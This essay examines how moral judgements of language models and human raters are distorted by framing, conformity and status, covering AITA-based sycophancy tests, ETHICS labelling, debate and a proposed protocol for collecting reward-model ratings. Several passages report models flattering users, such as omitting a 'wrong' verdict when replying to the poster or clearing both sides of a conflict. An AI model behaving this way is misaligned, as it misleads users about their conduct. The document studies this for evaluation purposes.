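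The study had no neutral user to compare with, because even a generic opening led the models to guess a profession. It can therefore show that ratings differ between professions, but not which ratings are distorted. The four turns of talk about work also differed between professions, so some of the differences in ratings may come from the wording rather than the profession. The researchers repeated each conversation 30 times, but this doesn't remove that problem.

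### The telling of the story and the form of the question

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had an AI model rewrite 2,939 of these stories without changing the conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. In a separate test on 100 original stories, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the stories.

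| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to blame or excuse the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view, without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the story | 55.0% |

Even trivial edits to the stories probably had some effect on the verdicts, which changed in 7.5% of cases. The researchers attribute these changes to random variation, because when they asked about the original stories three times, the three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases. But three answers fail to match more often than a single new answer differs from the usual one, so the 7.5% should be compared with a figure lower than 8.3%.

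The added sentences didn't always shift the models' verdicts the way they would shift a flatterer's. Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by up to 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which was meant to excuse the narrator, also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

The bottom row matters most for evaluation. With the standard instructions, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases. When they saw only the story, as they would in an ordinary chat, they did so in 9%, and in another 21% they gave no verdict. The researchers had picked equal numbers of stories for each verdict, so these rates are not typical of the forum. Another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people who checked a sample chose the same category only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time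 on whether a reply faulted the narrator at all, so sorting errors can't explain most of the drop.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that called a poster's behaviour wrong in an independent assessment often left that verdict out of their replies to the poster. A developer who scores only the independent assessments will overestimate how often users are told they were wrong.

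Reasoning models were not clearly more consistent than other models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed with the form of the question.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes another test, which presents the same conflict from each party's side and counts a model as sycophantic if it clears both narrators. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy in small recent models on an older test, where 22 of 24 results were 0%. Yet on the paired test, three models cleared both narrators in at least 60% of the stories. The sample had only ten prompts. The paired test also allows only two verdicts, so a model that finds neither party at fault has to clear both and is counted as sycophantic.

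### Whose verdicts count as correct

The human labels in these tests are also stated judgements, and people gave them under varying conditions. For ETHICS, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write most of the scenarios. Other workers then relabelled them. For justice, deontology and commonsense morality, the researchers kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed. Nothing in the published procedure suggests that these workers saw one another's labels.

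In several parts of ETHICS, the workers judged what an ordinary person would find reasonable or prefer, which may differ from their own beliefs. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When workers in India relabelled the short commonsense scenarios, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches.

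Agreement is high partly because the researchers deliberately left out divisive topics and dropped examples on which workers disagreed. ETHICS can therefore test whether a model judges it wrong to paint a room with someone's blood, but it reveals little about how a model answers closely balanced questions, on which people's own answers are least stable.

The longer commonsense stories in ETHICS come from r/AmItheAsshole, where people can read earlier comments before giving a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues kept stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They counted each upvote on a comment containing a verdict as a vote, so one popular comment could supply nearly all of a story's votes. Some readers may also have upvoted a comment because it was funny.

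Conformity alone probably didn't create the 95% majorities. If readers would privately split 80 to 20, and one in six of the minority went along with the majority, as on the Polish video call, the public split would be about 83 to 17. Voting could widen the gap if readers mostly see comments that are already popular, or if readers who disagree leave without voting. The voters have also heard only the narrator's side, so even a unanimous verdict applies only to that account.

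Reddit users may also have answered a different question from the one the model was asked. Rodionov and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 of these long stories. It matched the Reddit verdict 60% of the time when asked whether a normal American would call the story's author an "asshole", and 78% when asked whether the author did the right thing. A person can do the wrong thing without deserving the insult, so some of these mismatches may not be moral errors.

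### Why a model should sometimes change its answer

A test that only counts how often models yield would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answer, even after a user supplied a fact that made its verdict wrong. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the instruction to judge independently reduced yielding to helpful notes as much as yielding to misleading ones.

Even an opinion without reasons can justify a change if it comes from a reliable source. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that an act is wrong, and an independent adviser who is right about such cases 80% of the time calls it acceptable. The odds that the act is wrong fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 37%, so the model should change its verdict. If the adviser is right only half the time, the odds should not change. An unsourced note about what "leading experts" think deserves little weight because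 the model can't check it. A user's remark that a certain answer would make them happy is not evidence about the act.

It can also be good for a model to yield more easily in one direction than the other. Blandfort and colleagues found that models tended to link bad traits with poor people, but that cues moved them away from this stereotype more easily than towards it.

Researchers could test whether a model changes its moral judgements for good reasons by letting it answer first and then varying the reply. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses part of this design by having the model answer before the user disagrees. A fuller version would compare bare disagreement with a relevant new fact, and would also repeat the question without objecting, to measure how often the answer changes anyway. The model should change its answer more often in response to the new fact than to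 bare disagreement, and an angry tone should not affect how often it changes in either case.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of 22 models gave different answers when the context changed, but the models whose ordinary answers were closest to people's did not necessarily shift in the same way as people. Training models to shift exactly as people do would be risky, because people also change their answers to please whoever is listening.

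## Which judgements to count and how to collect them

A rater may call an act wrong when alone, acceptable after a discussion, and wrong again a week later. Anyone collecting moral judgements then has to decide which answer to use. The choice depends partly on whether pressure makes a judgement worse or only different.

### Does conformity make judgements less reliable?

Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020) argue in *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons* that there is strong reason to think conformity makes moral judgements unreliable, even though many people seem to conform because they take other people's views as evidence and not just to fit in. They see this as a problem for some theories of moral knowledge and for the idea that humility is a moral virtue, presumably because humble people defer more readily.

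Other people's views can be good evidence. Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that each of five people gets them right 60% of the time. One of the five thinks an act is wrong, then learns that the other four, who judged independently, all think it is fine. Each verdict favours its answer by odds of 3:2. The person's own verdict cancels one of the four, and the remaining three give odds of 27:8, or about 77%, that the act is fine, so the person should switch.

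This reply assumes that the four judged independently. If all five people judge independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority is right only as often as that one person, which is 60% of the time. If each of the four goes along with the first person in half the cases where they disagree, the majority is right 62% of the time. If they go along in one case in six, as on the Polish video call, it is right 66% of the time.

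The loss is much greater in a large group. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. The majority is right only about 69% of the time if the judges speak in turn and each states whichever side is ahead after adding their own view to the earlier verdicts, or their own view if there is a tie. This is because once one side leads by two, everyone who follows repeats it, whatever they think. Conforming makes the later judges more accurate than they would be alone, but the collector learns nothing new from their answers.

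So the reply is right about the person who conforms, but Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is right about the collection as a whole. A collector should want the verdict each person reached before hearing anyone else's.

All this assumes that people do better than chance. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that majority voting makes weakly bad judgements worse. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, their independent majority is right 32% of the time, compared with 40% if they all copied one member.

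### What "right" means without moral facts

People who deny that there are moral facts can still call an answer mistaken if it differs from the view the same person would hold after careful thought. Irving and Askell propose a similar standard for AI training, namely the answer people would give with unlimited knowledge and time, and with their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for real people, who may not have an underlying rational self.

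On this view, the arithmetic above works only for people who would agree after reflection. If a hunter and a vegetarian would still disagree after unlimited thought, the hunter's judgement is weak evidence of what the vegetarian would conclude, and a majority of hunters would not make the vegetarian wrong. The collector can then only count how many people hold each view. Conformity distorts this count too, because some people in the minority state the majority's view instead of their own.

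### When status shapes the values themselves

A person's considered view may itself be a product of pressure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues this in a comment on *reminder morality is unsolved*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Wei Dai says people compete for status by displaying a virtue that their society came to admire, often by historical accident. Each has to outdo the others, so the standard keeps rising, "sometimes to an extreme, even absurd degree", and the change feels like moral progress to those involved. Wei Dai's example is filial piety in China, which became so demanding that people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

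If this is right, making a survey anonymous will not reveal better judgements. Someone who grew up admiring such sacrifices would presumably praise them anonymously too. Wei Dai adds that most people have little interest in questioning their values, so giving them time to reflect may not help either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also worry that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

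One could reply that people's real values are fairly stable, and that competition for status mostly changes the values they profess. The imagined scholarship interviews fit this reply, because people changed their public answers to suit the interviewers while their private answers stayed almost the same. But a single interview cannot show how decades of seeking respect have affected people's private answers.

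A better reply to Wei Dai is that a value can be good even if people adopted it to win respect. For example, some people become honest by competing for a reputation for honesty. Wei Dai's argument therefore also requires that what societies reward is largely arbitrary, and a few striking examples don't show how often it is.

Another participant in the discussion, who denies that there are moral facts, shares Wei Dai's concern about how people will reflect with the help of AI. They doubt that reflection has a single correct result but think some ways of reflecting are clearly bad. Someone collecting judgements can likewise remove known faults without knowing the right answers. Wei Dai's argument limits what better methods can achieve, but it gives no reason to let a domineering colleague decide a rating.

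### What each method can and cannot remove

| Method | Influence it reduces | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers before discussion | Persuasion and approval-seeking within the group | The employer's known wishes, party loyalty |
| Hiding other people's answers | Copying | Guesses about what most people think |
| Hiding the rater's name | Fear of disapproval or punishment | The wish to look good to oneself |
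| Hiding who acted | Favouring one's own side, reactions to rank | Bias about the act itself |
| Random order of cases | A push that one fixed order gives everybody | Order effects that only go one way |
| Repeated questions | Random variation | Any pressure that is there every time |
| Indirect survey techniques | Fear that one's own answer will come out | Sincere bias |
| Structured deliberation | Oversights, domination by one member | Persuasive but bad arguments |
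| Asking for reasons and values | Slogans, misunderstandings | Leading questions |

Raters who answer in private can still be influenced if they see how others answered. A paper quoted by Marginal Revolution found that people tend to conform to a group's moral judgements even when its members are absent. Collecting a private answer first takes little effort and still allows discussion later. Irving and Askell describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which people answered alone, and then only those who disagreed discussed the question in pairs and could update their answers. The study aimed to produce better data, but participants were identifying relations stated in a text, not judging right and wrong.

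Hiding who acted can remove relevant information, since bullying by a boss may do more harm than bullying by a colleague. The actor's political party is rarely relevant in this way. If it's unclear whether a detail matters, the collector can vary it at random between raters and see whether the verdicts change.

Randomising the order of cases only partly removes the effect of order. In the invented example of the woman and the trolley, she rated pulling the switch 3 if she saw it first and 5 if she had just condemned the push. Across many people like her, a random order gives an average of 4, not 3, because the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel. It is safer to give the two cases to different people, or to use only the case that each person saw first.

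### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of repeated questions. As in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The 404 participants each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice per session, in shuffled order. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The rate may be higher among ordinary raters, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and they were probably the more careful ones.

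Keswani and colleagues also trained simple models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5–16% higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients over time, which could mean they had worked out what mattered or were bored. Others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither, and say it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary. Choices alone don't show which, so anyone collecting judgements needs to ask people why their answers changed.

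Asking people to confirm a choice doesn't solve the problem. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, participants had to confirm in a window that they really wanted to give the kidney to the patient they had chosen. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs of patients, where their choices varied far more than that between sessions.

Repetition does allow a collector to correct for random slips. If one answer in ten flips at random, 18% of people will give different answers on two occasions, and the collector can work back from this 18% to the flip rate, f = 0.1. The corrected share is:

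**true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)**

An observed 82% becomes 0.72 / 0.8, or 90%. The correction assumes that everyone is equally likely to slip, whichever side they are on.

AI raters have the same problem. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families and found that their moral preferences changed with the number of options in the question. The models also had very similar moral profiles, roughly matching those common in rich Western democracies. Agreement among five AI raters may therefore be closer to one independent judgement than to five.

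### Indirect questions and structured discussion

Indirect survey techniques hide a person's view even from the researcher. In one version, each rater secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people hold the view. A collector would need six times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also doesn't reveal any particular rater's view, so it is more useful for checking whether raters are hiding their views than for everyday labelling. Response decoupling requires only one extra question, but it did little to narrow partisan gaps.

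Structured deliberation is meant to let people consider each other's arguments without the pressure of a discussion. In the *Delphi technique*, which Irving and Askell mention as a method used in forecasting, people answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. For moral questions, it seems wiser for the summary to leave out how many people took each side and to give the same number of reasons for both, since a count alone can sway people. This suggestion is an inference from the conformity experiments, not a result from a trial of the technique.

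### Asking for values instead of verdicts

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, suggest asking people what matters to them in a situation and then working out how those values fit together. They tried this with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant picked a difficult question that somebody might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
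2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to when answering her. If they replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask about choices they had made themselves or about people they admired.
3. The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for, such as ways to help the girl make her own choice. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.
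4. Participants read three stories in which somebody moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser.
5. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result is a *moral graph*. The PageRank algorithm, known for ranking web pages, then picked out the values to which the arrows led.

A typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw their own value's position in the graph, 89% thought it was fair. The method also scored higher on questions about trust and representation than two deliberations on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements.

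Klingefjord and colleagues also report that expertise rose to the top. In 60 of the conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, the value these participants expressed most often climbed in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence is thin because it concerns one value that came up in about 13 conversations.

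The interviews seem a good way to get past slogans, but the stories are a weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and people follow a chatbot's moral advice even when it gives no reasons, so some of the agreement about which value was wiser may come from the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest using real accounts from users instead. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story that goes from the second value to the first. If most people approve of both directions, the arrow shows only that the stories are persuasive.

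The 89% measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a view that isn't theirs. In the clipboard experiment, many participants accepted and defended the opposite of what they had just said. Approving a chatbot-written card is better evidence of a person's view than that, since participants could edit the card, but it would be worth asking them a month later to pick their own card from several.

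Wei Dai's argument also applies to the moral graph. Participants judge which change looks like growing wiser, and Wei Dai argues that absurd escalation looks like that to the people taking part in it. People who admired the sacrifice of flesh for a parent would probably have drawn an arrow towards it. Asking participants whom they admire also brings status back into the interview.

### Testing the people who judge

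Irving and Askell argued that researchers should test human judges experimentally before relying on them to train AI. They focused on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. AI systems in 2019 could not argue well enough in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with human debaters and questions whose answers the experimenters already knew.

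Irving and Askell's informal trials showed how much the format matters. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions. Irving and Askell also want to know whether some people are better judges than others and whether training helps. Brief training improved forecasters' accuracy for a year or more, but nobody can score moral verdicts against later events.

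They illustrate a way round this with an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, two economists who sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded either White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply, and one doesn't have to know who deserved the job to see that it shouldn't have. Likewise, one doesn't have to know whether reading a sister's diary is wrong to see that the verdict shouldn't depend on whether a supervisor is watching.

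### A rating protocol and a test

The protocol below combines these methods for raters who choose between two AI answers to a moral question. It is a proposal, and most of the evidence comes from students and online panels, so we can only infer its value for paid raters.

1. The rater reads the case alone, without seeing other raters' answers or an AI's suggestion. The case leaves out names and parties unless they matter.
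2. The rater says whether the act was wrong, how sure they are and why, and only then sees the two AI answers, in random order, and picks the better one. If the employer has rules about what counts as a good answer, the rater applies them in a separate question.
3. The people who review the work see a code instead of the rater's name, and pay does not depend on agreeing with anyone.
4. If raters disagree, each of them reads equally many reasons for both sides, without names or counts, and answers again in private.
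5. Two weeks later, raters get back every case on which they switched sides and one in ten of the others. The others show how often answers change anyway.
6. The developer keeps all the answers. It trains on the new answer if the rater stands by it after two weeks and can explain the change, and otherwise on the original one.

The last rule is imperfect, because a bad argument can have a lasting effect and people sometimes repeat an answer to seem consistent. But it gives less weight to answers people gave only to end a disagreement.

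To measure a particular pressure, the developer can add it at random. Suppose that, before answering, a third of raters read that four earlier raters preferred answer A, a third read that four preferred B, and a third read nothing. Both statements can be true if enough people have already rated the pair. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| What raters read first | Picked A at once | Picked A two weeks later, reading nothing |
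|---|---|---|
| "Four preferred A" | 66% | 63% |
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| "Four preferred B" | 53% | 57% |

The statements produced a 13-point gap, and nearly half of it remained two weeks later, when the statements were no longer shown. That remaining six-point gap looks like a change in the judgements people held, while the rest may have been a wish to fit in or a passing doubt. Using two opposite statements means the test needs far fewer picks. An 80% chance of detecting the 13-point gap takes about 220 picks per group, whereas comparing only "Four preferred B" with no statement would take about 780. Detecting the six-point gap takes about 1,040 per group. These figures assume one pick per rater, and a company that collects many picks from each person would need more.

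Because statements are randomly assigned to raters, the developer can also estimate the effect of the pressure as a separate term when training the reward model, so that it is not included in the scores. This works only for pressures that vary between raters. If everyone at a company knows which answers the client likes, comparing raters within the company will not reveal the effect, and the developer would have to give the same cases to raters who work for someone else.
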